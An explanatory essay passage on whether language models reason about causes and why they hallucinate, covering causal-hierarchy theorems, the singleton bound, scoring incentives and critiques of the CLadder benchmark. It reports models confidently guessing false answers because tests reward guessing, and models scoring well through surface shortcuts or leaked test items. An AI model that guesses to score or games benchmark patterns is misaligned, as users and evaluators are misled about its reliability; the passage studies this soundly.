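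Their central idea is the meta causal model. Take a causal model *M*₁ of some part of the world, and a second model *M*₂ whose variables describe facts about *M*₁. *M*₂ is meta to *M*₁ if we can answer questions about interventions in *M*₁ just by observing *M*₂. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes, which national wealth could easily explain. In a simplified version, a fair coin toss decides whether a country is rich. A rich country has high chocolate consumption if a second coin comes up heads, and many laureates if a third does. Other countries have neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, but making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share of all countries with many laureates at one quarter. We could not learn this from data on chocolate and prizes alone. Now let *M*₂ have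 a single variable whose value is the causal diagram of *M*₁, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes. Anyone who observes that value can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes, and can conclude that forcing people to eat chocolate would not affect the number of prizes.

For a language model, sentences that describe such diagrams are ordinary observations. The model can learn which causal statements go with which causal questions, and this association between pieces of text lets it answer questions about interventions involving chocolate. It will pick up popular false beliefs about causes in the same way.

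Zečević and colleagues then go further than their formal work supports. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because its training data contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training error. They conclude that the models are "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge but will not generalise it. They list three things that a proof would need, and describe two of them as arguably infeasible to check. They tested the third, whether the models give the expected causal facts, mainly on models from 2022 and earlier, with mixed results.

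Zečević and colleagues' own tests include a case that fits the conjecture badly. GPT-4 correctly answered all six of their questions about causal chains among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. Ordinary text doesn't state what a Quab causes, though much of it implies the general rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A model that applies this rule to Quabs is making an inference, if a very simple one. But the researchers suspected that GPT-4's training data had included an earlier version of their paper, so this is weak evidence, and fresh tests of causal reasoning are a better guide.

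Pearl also kept part of his original view. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and that someone who asked it about an inoculation problem with the same causal structure as the firing squad would have to prompt it again from scratch. But he also compared the situation to learning from teachers who had themselves learned from books. Most doctors learned this way that smoking causes lung cancer, and it would be odd to say they do not know it because they never ran the study. Learning a cause from text therefore cannot by itself be a defect. If there is a defect, it would be an inability to apply what one has read to a new case.

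### Learning how to run an experiment

Lampinen and colleagues argue that a system could learn from text how to find causes, and that this would be more useful than learning a list of them. They ask whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments and then make new discoveries.

The researchers first tested this with a small artificial agent in a world of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed each round. An expert program set each variable in turn, measured the effect on the others, and then used the results to push one target variable as high as possible. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert and never acted during training. In those records, D never influenced E. The researchers then put the agent in new worlds where D was the best way to raise E. It ran the experiments, found the link and got close to the best possible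 result. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever action had worked best or following correlations.

This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem. The training data contained no link between D and E, so the agent didn't infer the link from them. It learned a procedure from those data and used it to collect information about interventions when needed. When Lampinen and colleagues let agents only observe at the test stage, observation was not enough.

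The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, in a text game. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined which object earned a reward. The model saw four worked examples in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two, and then had to discover by experiment that the third now decided the reward. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and the researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features. The result shows that next-word prediction can produce a usable strategy for finding causes in a very simple setting with considerable help, but not that a model will think of the right experiment in a hospital.

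What a model can learn about causes therefore depends heavily on what it can do in use. A model looking for a fault in a program can change a line, run the program and see whether the fault disappears, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. A model reading a case file can only ask for more documents, so it is closer to the agents that had to watch.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. This holds however the system was built or trained.

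To see why, suppose an agent in the invented hospital bets on whether a patient will recover. We tell it that everybody has taken the drug and that some outside event will prevent recovery in a share *q* of cases. The best bet changes from "yes" to "no" when (1 − *q*) × P(Y | do(X)) falls to one half. If the drug gives a 70% recovery rate, this happens at *q* = 29%, and if the rate is 58%, it happens at 14%. An agent that always makes the best bet must switch at this point, so an observer can work out the causal effect from the value of *q* at which it switches. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal model, including links between variables the agent never observes.

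The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The agent must do nearly as well as possible under every local change to every relevant variable, and under every mixture of such changes. The best decision must depend on the state of the surroundings. The agent's own decision must not alter the things that determine its success, a condition that a diagnosis meets but a treatment does not. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that drops this condition. The theorem also has finely balanced exceptions, but they make up a vanishing share of all cases. If the agent's decisions fall somewhat short of the best, its causal model may be somewhat wrong and may leave out weak links.

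Nobody has shown that a current language model meets the main condition, and a high average score on familiar cases is far from enough, so the theorem does not prove that today's models understand causes. More usefully, it implies that if a model lacks an adequate causal model of its field, some change in circumstances would lead it to make bad decisions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To judge their risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms, and so would a medical AI. They also note that training an agent in many settings encourages it to learn a causal model, but it cannot learn one if the training data leave the causes undetermined.

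Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about goals in place of changing surroundings. Their agent acts step by step in a world with a finite number of states. It can see the whole state, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. Suppose that, for every goal made up of at most *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its choices determine a model of how the world responds to actions. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and *P̂* is the estimate one can extract from the agent's choices, then

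|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses either-or choices, since the agent's preference between two goals reveals which one it is more likely to achieve. For an agent that handles goals of 51 steps with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 10 percentage points for a fifty-fifty event and about 2 points for an event with a true probability of 1%. An agent this capable could therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred complication as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents need to learn only the more common transitions, but surgeons also need to account for rare ones. The researchers also prove that an agent concerned only with immediate results need not have a world model.

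A world model in this sense can predict the results of the agent's actions and still leave out some causes. If two features of a patient always change together, it may predict both correctly without showing which one causes the other. The assumptions also fit professional work poorly. A lawyer does not see everything the other side knows, and statutes change. A program on a test machine fits them better, because an agent can inspect its state and restart it repeatedly. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

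### Recalling a known cause and inferring a new one

A pharmacist might ask a model whether the antibiotic clarithromycin raises blood levels of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Researchers established long ago that it does, and the interaction appears in many textbooks. The hierarchy theorem is no obstacle here because the model only has to repeat a known fact, and a causal parrot that does so correctly is as useful for this question as a scientist. The pharmacist still has to worry about whether the model recalls such facts correctly, especially for drugs that few people have written about.

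Much professional work applies known causes to a case that nobody has described before. An elderly man on simvastatin takes clarithromycin for a chest infection and comes back a week later with aching muscles. Textbooks describe each link, from the antibiotic to the blood level to the muscle damage, but the doctor has to connect them and weigh them against the possibility that the infection itself is causing the aches. If the causal parrots conjecture is right and a model can only recite, it would do well on each link but poorly on the patient's case, which is worrying. The mathematics neither supports nor refutes this prediction. A model that has learned the links already has knowledge about interventions, and no theorem shows that it can't combine the links.

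The hierarchy theorem applies in full when the task is to infer a new cause from data, as when a hospital wants to know from its records whether a new sepsis protocol has reduced deaths. It applies to the hospital's statisticians as well as to a language model. A model can still help by suggesting confounders that the medical literature mentions, and Zečević and colleagues themselves think language models could give this kind of research a head start. But if a model's answer, based on the numbers alone, is that the protocol saved forty lives, the hospital should ask which assumptions the answer depends on and who can vouch for them.

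Lawyers often need the counterfactual, because a negligence claim usually depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway. A model could report the trial's 90% and 80% perfectly without helping the court decide whether the patient who took the drug and stayed ill would have recovered without it. A blood test showing that the drug had reached a toxic level in his body would be much better evidence.

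## What mathematics says about errors on rare facts

Even when a model only has to recall a fact, it may confidently give a wrong answer if few people have written about that fact. In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

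*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a base model should make such errors at a predictable minimum rate, even if every sentence in its training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that contains the birthday test, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and added an experiment on why finished assistants still guess. The result supports the claim that models fail in rare cases, but for a narrower range of facts than people often assume.

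### Turning a model into a judge

The proof starts with the task of judging whether a given answer is valid, which is different from answering questions. Take questions about birthdays, where each person has one right date and, ignoring leap years, 364 wrong ones. Half the test items pair a person with the right date, and the other half pair a person with a wrong date picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives a probability to each possible answer. We count a probability above 1/364 as accepting the date, and any other probability as rejecting it.

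Kalai and colleagues prove that

*H* ≥ 2*J* − *v*/*w* − δ

where *H* is the share of the model's own answers that are false and *J* is the share of the test it gets wrong as a judge. The small correction *v*/*w* divides the largest number of valid answers to any question by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays it is 2/364, because "I don't know" also counts as valid. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

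To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose the judge accepts a particular wrong date for some woman's birthday. Half the test items about her are false, and these are spread evenly over 364 wrong dates, so that date comes up once in 728 items. The judge accepts a date only if the model gives it more than once in 364 times when asked for her birthday. The model therefore gives this wrong date at least twice as often as the judge wrongly accepts it in the test.

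The judge can also go wrong by rejecting right answers. Suppose it rejects 30% of the answers in real text. It then gets 30% of the true half of the test wrong, or 15% of the whole test. If the model is calibrated, it also puts about 30% of its probability on the answers the judge rejects. Very little of that can be on valid answers, because each question has at most two and the model gives each rejected answer at most 1/364. More than 29% must therefore be on wrong dates, which is again about twice the judging error.

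A model with no information about a person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The theorem implies that at least 99.5% of the model's answers about this person are false. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

### What calibration does in the proof

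When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The proof requires a much weaker form of calibration. It uses only the answers to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model puts on those answers and the share of real text they make up.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model put too much probability on its high-rated answers as a group, it could lower its average training penalty (−log *p*) by scaling those probabilities down slightly and redistributing the difference. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the penalty would change under this rescaling, so when δ is large, a simple adjustment would still reduce the penalty. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities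 closely matched how often it was right, and the match got worse after post-training.

Because of the calibration term, the theorem also allows a model that always says "I don't know". Such a model never states a falsehood, but it puts all its probability on a phrase that rarely follows a question in real text. Its δ is therefore close to 1, which cancels the rest of the bound.

The calibration in the proof concerns how closely a model's output resembles its training text, so the result does not mean that stating confidence accurately is a fault. A model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would do badly on the proof's measure, yet any confidence it did state could match how often it was right.

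### Why singletons matter

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, and a model trained on enough text can tell good spelling from bad even in a new sentence. Training on a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict another person's, because there is no pattern to learn.

For birthdays missing from the training text, the judge is wrong half the time on average, whatever probabilities the model assigns. This is because training cannot depend on dates the model never saw, so the proof can treat those dates as if they were picked at random after training finished. The model's rate of false answers is at least about twice the judge's error rate, so it must be at least about the share of questions that concern birthdays the model never saw.

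Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often facts missing from a text will come up, even though nobody can count them. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only specimen of their species, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5%. The estimate comes from removing each butterfly in turn and asking whether its species would have been new to a naturalist who had caught only the other 999. This is true of exactly those 50. Statisticians call the probability of meeting something new the missing mass.

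A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is called a singleton. If 20% of the birthday statements in the data are singletons, then about 20% of those in further text of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays do not appear in the training data. A calibrated base model therefore has to get about 20% of birthday answers wrong.

The singletons indicate how much is missing from the training data, but the theorem does not imply that a model gets the singletons themselves wrong. To show that the bound can hardly be improved, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learner that memorises every birthday it sees, even once, and guesses only the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate. Real models may well fail to memorise something they have read only once, but this theorem does not cover that additional weakness.

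The 20% is also a share of statements, not people. In 100 million birthday statements, 20 million people might appear once each, while 2 million better-known people account for the other 80 million statements. About nine in ten people in the data would then be singletons. The bound assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them, so the error rate should be far above 20% for someone who asks only about obscure people and far below it for someone who asks only about presidents.

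### The bound in numbers

For facts without a pattern, the full result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

*H* ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the singleton rate, *w* is again the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the terms are:

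| Term | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0 |
| Minus 2/364 | 0.5 |
| Minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | 1.5 |
| Lower bound, before subtracting δ | 18.0 |

The share of the model's answers that are false is at least about 18% minus the model's calibration error. The simple learner that memorises everything stays below about 20.1%, so the two figures are close. The *Nature* paper has the same constants as the preprint.

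The third term accounts for chance in which examples ended up in the training data, and it grows as the collection shrinks. With a million examples it is almost 12 percentage points, which cuts the bound to about 8%. With ten thousand it is 90 points, and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound was much looser for questions like these. At the same 99% certainty, it subtracted 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that ratio is 1 to 364, so this term alone would subtract 82 percentage points. They had in mind facts with far more false alternatives, such as a post about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and why. They suggest that if half of all such posts are singletons, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes.

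### Which errors the bound explains

The singleton bound applies to facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as a hearing date in a small court or the name of a patient's previous doctor. It does not apply to the interest due on a debt, because a rule determines it, and Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about such things. Much of what a lawyer or doctor needs to know falls between these two kinds. For example, a drug's side effects are partly predictable from those of similar drugs, but the theorem assumes that no such prediction is possible.

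The theorem also fails to explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors want people to find their work, so even an article that nobody cites usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. References should therefore have a low singleton rate, which gives little reason to expect models to invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how a neural network stores titles, which is less reliable than an ordinary database built from the same text. Important judgments also appear in many places, because courts and commentators cite them repeatedly, so a lawyer can't assume that a much-cited case is safe from such errors.

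The more general inequality, with its factor of two, also covers other kinds of error, because anything that makes answers hard to judge also makes them hard to produce. One possible cause is that the model is of the wrong type. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same words beginning with "He". Such a model must be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and training it on more text would not help. In 2025 DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it received the word as a few tokens and not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

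Some problems are hard for any computer, such as decrypting a message without the key. The proof assumes the training text contains no errors, so any errors there also add to the total.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* limits its claim to calibrated models, and in the same paper Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, as long as it says "I don't know" to everything else. According to Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

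Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every model must hallucinate somewhere if people use it as a general problem solver. They treat the right answers as a function that some computer program could calculate, and count any output that differs from that function as a hallucination. No model can learn every computable function, so every model must get some answers wrong. This conclusion differs from Kalai and Vempala's but is compatible with it, because the two papers define hallucination differently. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count even "I don't know" as a failure, since it isn't the right answer. Their argument gives no error rate and does not show that the failures will occur in questions anybody wants to ask. A hospital choosing software would learn little from it, because no clinician or textbook can answer every possible question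 either.

Other theorists have found a trade-off closer to the one users face. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Similarly, a system that declines every question about birthdays missing from its training data makes no mistakes, but it doesn't give users the dates they asked for.

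The theorem supports the stochastic parrots critique's prediction that language models will invent rare facts. But it applies to any method that learns to imitate a body of text from a limited sample, whether or not that method predicts one word at a time, uses a neural network, or grasps meaning. A system that fully understood what a birthday is would be no better at guessing one. An expert genealogist would also have to invent dates if she had to write realistic birthday notices, in the same mix as a newspaper's, without looking anything up. She avoids this in her ordinary work because she isn't required to imitate newspapers and can stop when she doesn't know.

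### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film database entries, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The singleton share alone would suggest a steeper rise, but the bound also subtracts miscalibration, which rose as well.

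Miao and Kearns then trained four small neural language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies giving a birth date, home town, employer and so on. More singletons again meant more hallucination. They also deliberately worsened the calibration of the smallest model, using training data with a singleton share of about 28%. Late in training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. The model became overconfident about these biographies and less likely to generate low-confidence statements, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when prompted for particular facts stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

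These results support the theory's central idea, that a model can produce fewer falsehoods if it matches its training data less closely. They are less useful as a guide to training. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition improved them by only 8–10%. All four models are tiny by current standards, the facts appeared in only a few fixed formats, and a model trained this way may produce the repeated facts too often.

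### Why assistants still guess

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and all three got it wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The singleton bound does not apply to these assistants because they were finished products, which their developers could have trained to say "I don't know".

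Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule a guess can only help, since even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Developers use test scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model, so they select for guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know."

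The preprint examines ten influential tests, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so even there a model may score higher by making something up than by admitting it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same case to a general audience, and adds that a few extra tests for hallucination will not help while the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

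A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by about six percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56, so it would have got most of the questions it had declined wrong.

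These numbers are also some evidence against the incentive theory. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining to answer lowered its accuracy on this test. Scoring rules put pressure on developers, but a company that cares about errors can resist it.

### Making a wrong answer cost something

An old remedy is to deduct points for errors. Some national exams in India do this, as the American SAT once did. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, then an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint.)

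| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

An answer held with 80% confidence earns 0.8 points on average under plain accuracy scoring. If the scoring penalizes errors enough to require 90% confidence, the same answer loses one point on average, so the model should say "I don't know". The right threshold for a task depends on how serious an error would be.

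Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A model can then guess freely in a quiz and abstain when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, whether a model that often abstains outscores one that usually guesses will depend on the scoring rule, and developers can keep arguing about which rule is fair.

In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models of the time, again with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucination, a consistency check. The model answers a question twice, then compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Without a stated penalty, the check made every model less accurate, since it threw out some right answers along with the wrong ones. With a stated penalty of 1, it improved every model's score:

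| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with check | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that prevents errors. The check also helped at the higher penalties. It helped even at a stated penalty of zero, where the researchers changed it so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

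At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions set scoring rules under which answering with less than 75% confidence would lower the expected score. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results don't measure current error rates on rare facts.

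The experiment shows that a scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look good or bad. No model was trained under the new rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if the main tests adopted them. Its questions also had short, checkable answers. A legal memo may contain forty statements of varying importance, and a sensible colleague would hedge some of them and leave others out. A single choice between answering and abstaining does not capture those decisions.

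Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question. A nurse who asks about a dose doesn't specify that a wrong answer loses nine points. Unless whoever installed the system included the stakes in its instructions, the model has to infer them from the question, and this experiment didn't test whether it can.

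## Tests of causal reasoning

Mathematics does not settle whether a language model can apply what it has read about causes to a new case, so researchers have tested this. The models of 2023 did badly mostly because they lacked the ability. It is less clear why the models of 2026 sometimes fail. Faulty tests explain some of their low scores, and probably some of their high ones. Their clearest weakness is that they often give advice without warning the user that a correlation proves little, even when they are able to explain why.

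In early work from 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models scored 97% on a test of which of two named things, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other, and 92% on a test of everyday counterfactuals. In the thesis *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the computer scientist Zhijing Jin objects that such tests draw on causal knowledge from the training data. A model could therefore pass them by recall alone, as the causal parrots conjecture predicts.

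### CLadder

Jin and colleagues built CLadder in 2023 to test causal inference separately from recall. A program picks a small causal diagram, usually with three or four yes-or-no factors, and a type of question about association, intervention or a counterfactual. It then sets the probabilities, calculates the answer using Pearl's rules and uses templates to put everything into English. The 10,112 questions have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. To make recall less useful, some stories contain an absurd cause or effect, such as ear shape, or invented words such as "zory" and "qixy".

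Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint a question about whether taking a drug increases the chance of freckles. Some patients assigned the drug don't take it, and some who aren't assigned it do. An unobserved factor may influence both who takes the drug and who has freckles. Of the patients assigned the drug, 59% take it and 29% have freckles. Of those not assigned it, 18% take it and 30% have freckles.

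Comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't could mislead because of the unobserved factor. Assigning the drug to 100 patients makes 41 more of them take it and leaves one fewer with freckles. If assignment affects freckles only by getting people to take the drug, then taking it lowers the chance of freckles by about 1/41, or 2.4 percentage points, for patients whose behaviour the assignment changed, so the answer is no.

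GPT-3 scored 50%, about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5 scored 52% and GPT-4 scored 62%. A prompt that took GPT-4 through six steps, from drawing the diagram to doing the arithmetic, raised its score to 70%. GPT-4 read the diagrams almost perfectly and got 99% of the arithmetic right, but scored only about 50% on identifying the type of causal question and on deriving the formula. It seems to lack a quite specific ability. GPT-4 did as well with invented words as with ordinary stories, so its score didn't depend on familiar vocabulary. The only human comparison is one expert, who answered 82% of a sample of 50 questions correctly.

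Scores have since risen a great deal. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the same program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 got 81% of them right when it answered directly and 95% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.6 Sol got 84% and 94%, respectively.

### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst do not think these scores show causal reasoning. In October 2026 they reported that CLadder's program leaves patterns in its questions that often reveal the answer. Many questions about the effect of an action begin with two probabilities, and comparing them is nearly always enough to answer correctly. In the freckles question, 29% is lower than 30%, so a model can answer no to "increase?" without considering who took the drug.

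To test how well such patterns predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple method that combines the votes of many small decision trees, on surface features alone. These included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether words like "increase" or "not" appeared. The random forest answered 87% of the questions correctly. Small language models could also learn the patterns. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training, and all passed 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions and 94% after 16,000. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which would be surprising if they were learning to reason.

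Copies of CLadder are widely available online, so recent models may well have trained on it. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. Generating new questions with the same program doesn't solve this problem, because a model that has learned the program's patterns can use them on questions it has never seen.

When the researchers then removed the causal diagram and the background from the questions, five frontier models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which should have made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Single words also affected the models' answers more than they should have. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from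 "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time.

The deletions are weaker evidence than they look. The program supplies the probabilities that the right formula needs, so somebody who knows causal inference can often guess the missing diagram. In the freckles question, most people who have studied drug trials could guess it from the words "assigned" and "taking". Common sense may explain part of the remaining accuracy after the numbers were deleted, since drugs rarely cause freckles. The single-word test also used GPT-5.2 under the label that elsewhere in the paper means answering without extended reasoning. In that mode, the model gets 75% of such questions right, compared with 99% when it reasons first.

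The scores on different types of question also fit poorly with the idea that the best models only use shortcuts:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answering directly | GPT-5.5, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 97% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 57% | 95% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 49% | 70% | 94% |
| All types | 87% | 81% | 95% |

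Collider bias is a false impression that two things are linked, which arises when we look only at cases selected for an effect they share. If talent and good looks both help people become famous, the two may seem negatively related among celebrities even if they are unrelated in general. In CLadder's questions about collider bias, the correct answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no and the answer to "does X not affect Y?" is always yes, so the wording alone determines the answer. A model that had learned the program's patterns should find these questions easy, but GPT-5.2 got only 59% right even when it reasoned first. This result counts against the shortcut theory, but it doesn't show strong causal reasoning either.

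The last type resembles Pearl's firing squad, where fixed rules determine what would have happened. Here the random forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 70% without reasoning first and 94% with it. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.5 worked the answers out. It could still have learned subtler patterns than the random forest's features capture, and Clarke and colleagues are right that nobody can rule this out without seeing the training data.

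A high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, because a model could have seen the answers during training. Nor does it show that the model can't reason causally. Finding out would require a different test, with questions whose answers the model hasn't seen.

### A second exam with contradictory results

Clarke and colleagues tested eleven language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on *CounterBench*, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions built separately from the CLadder test, with invented names and formal rules. All the models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, so even those that excelled at CLadder seemed to be guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that skill at CLadder does not carry over to other tests.

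However, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report very different scores on the same benchmark. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored about 50% whether or not it reasoned first, but Wang and colleagues report a score of 84%. The other five frontier models Wang and colleagues tested scored between 77% and 86%. Clarke and colleagues required a one-word answer, which may have hurt the models, but neither paper explains the disagreement. Until someone does, the chance-level scores are not good evidence that frontier models cannot handle counterfactuals.

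The random forest, trained only on CLadder, got 79% on the new test, and the small models trained on CLadder got between 59% and 72%. These scores make the result stranger, because if frontier models had learned the same shortcuts from leaked questions, some of that advantage should have carried over to the new test. The random forest's success also means that the two tests share surface patterns, so the 84% score is not clear evidence of reasoning either.

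### Taking away the familiar words

Yu and Zhou tested for a different shortcut, in which a model answers a question about smoking and cancer, for example, from what it has read about them, with little use of the numbers. They replaced the meaningful names in CLadder questions with symbols such as X₁ and X₂ and kept the probabilities and causal structure the same. A model that calculates its answers should answer both versions the same way.

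The tests covered fourteen models, almost all of them publicly downloadable, ranging from 3.8 billion to roughly a trillion parameters. On CLadder's questions about interventions, the average score fell from 62% to 54% for the five smaller models and from 64% to 57.5% for the nine larger ones. The smaller models lost most on topics where people have strong expectations, dropping 21 points on vaccines and 12 on smoking. On questions about association, they lost nothing on average. This is reasonable evidence that the models were using what they had already learned about vaccines and smoking.

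On two other tests, where models choose the most likely cause, effect or counterfactual outcome in everyday situations, the larger models' scores fell by 18 and 30 points. These drops are less informative because replacing the nouns removes information that causal reasoning depends on. For example, "A woman drops a glass on the tiles" becomes "A X₁ drops a X₂ on the X₃", and nobody could say whether X₂ will break without knowing that it is made of something brittle, like glass.

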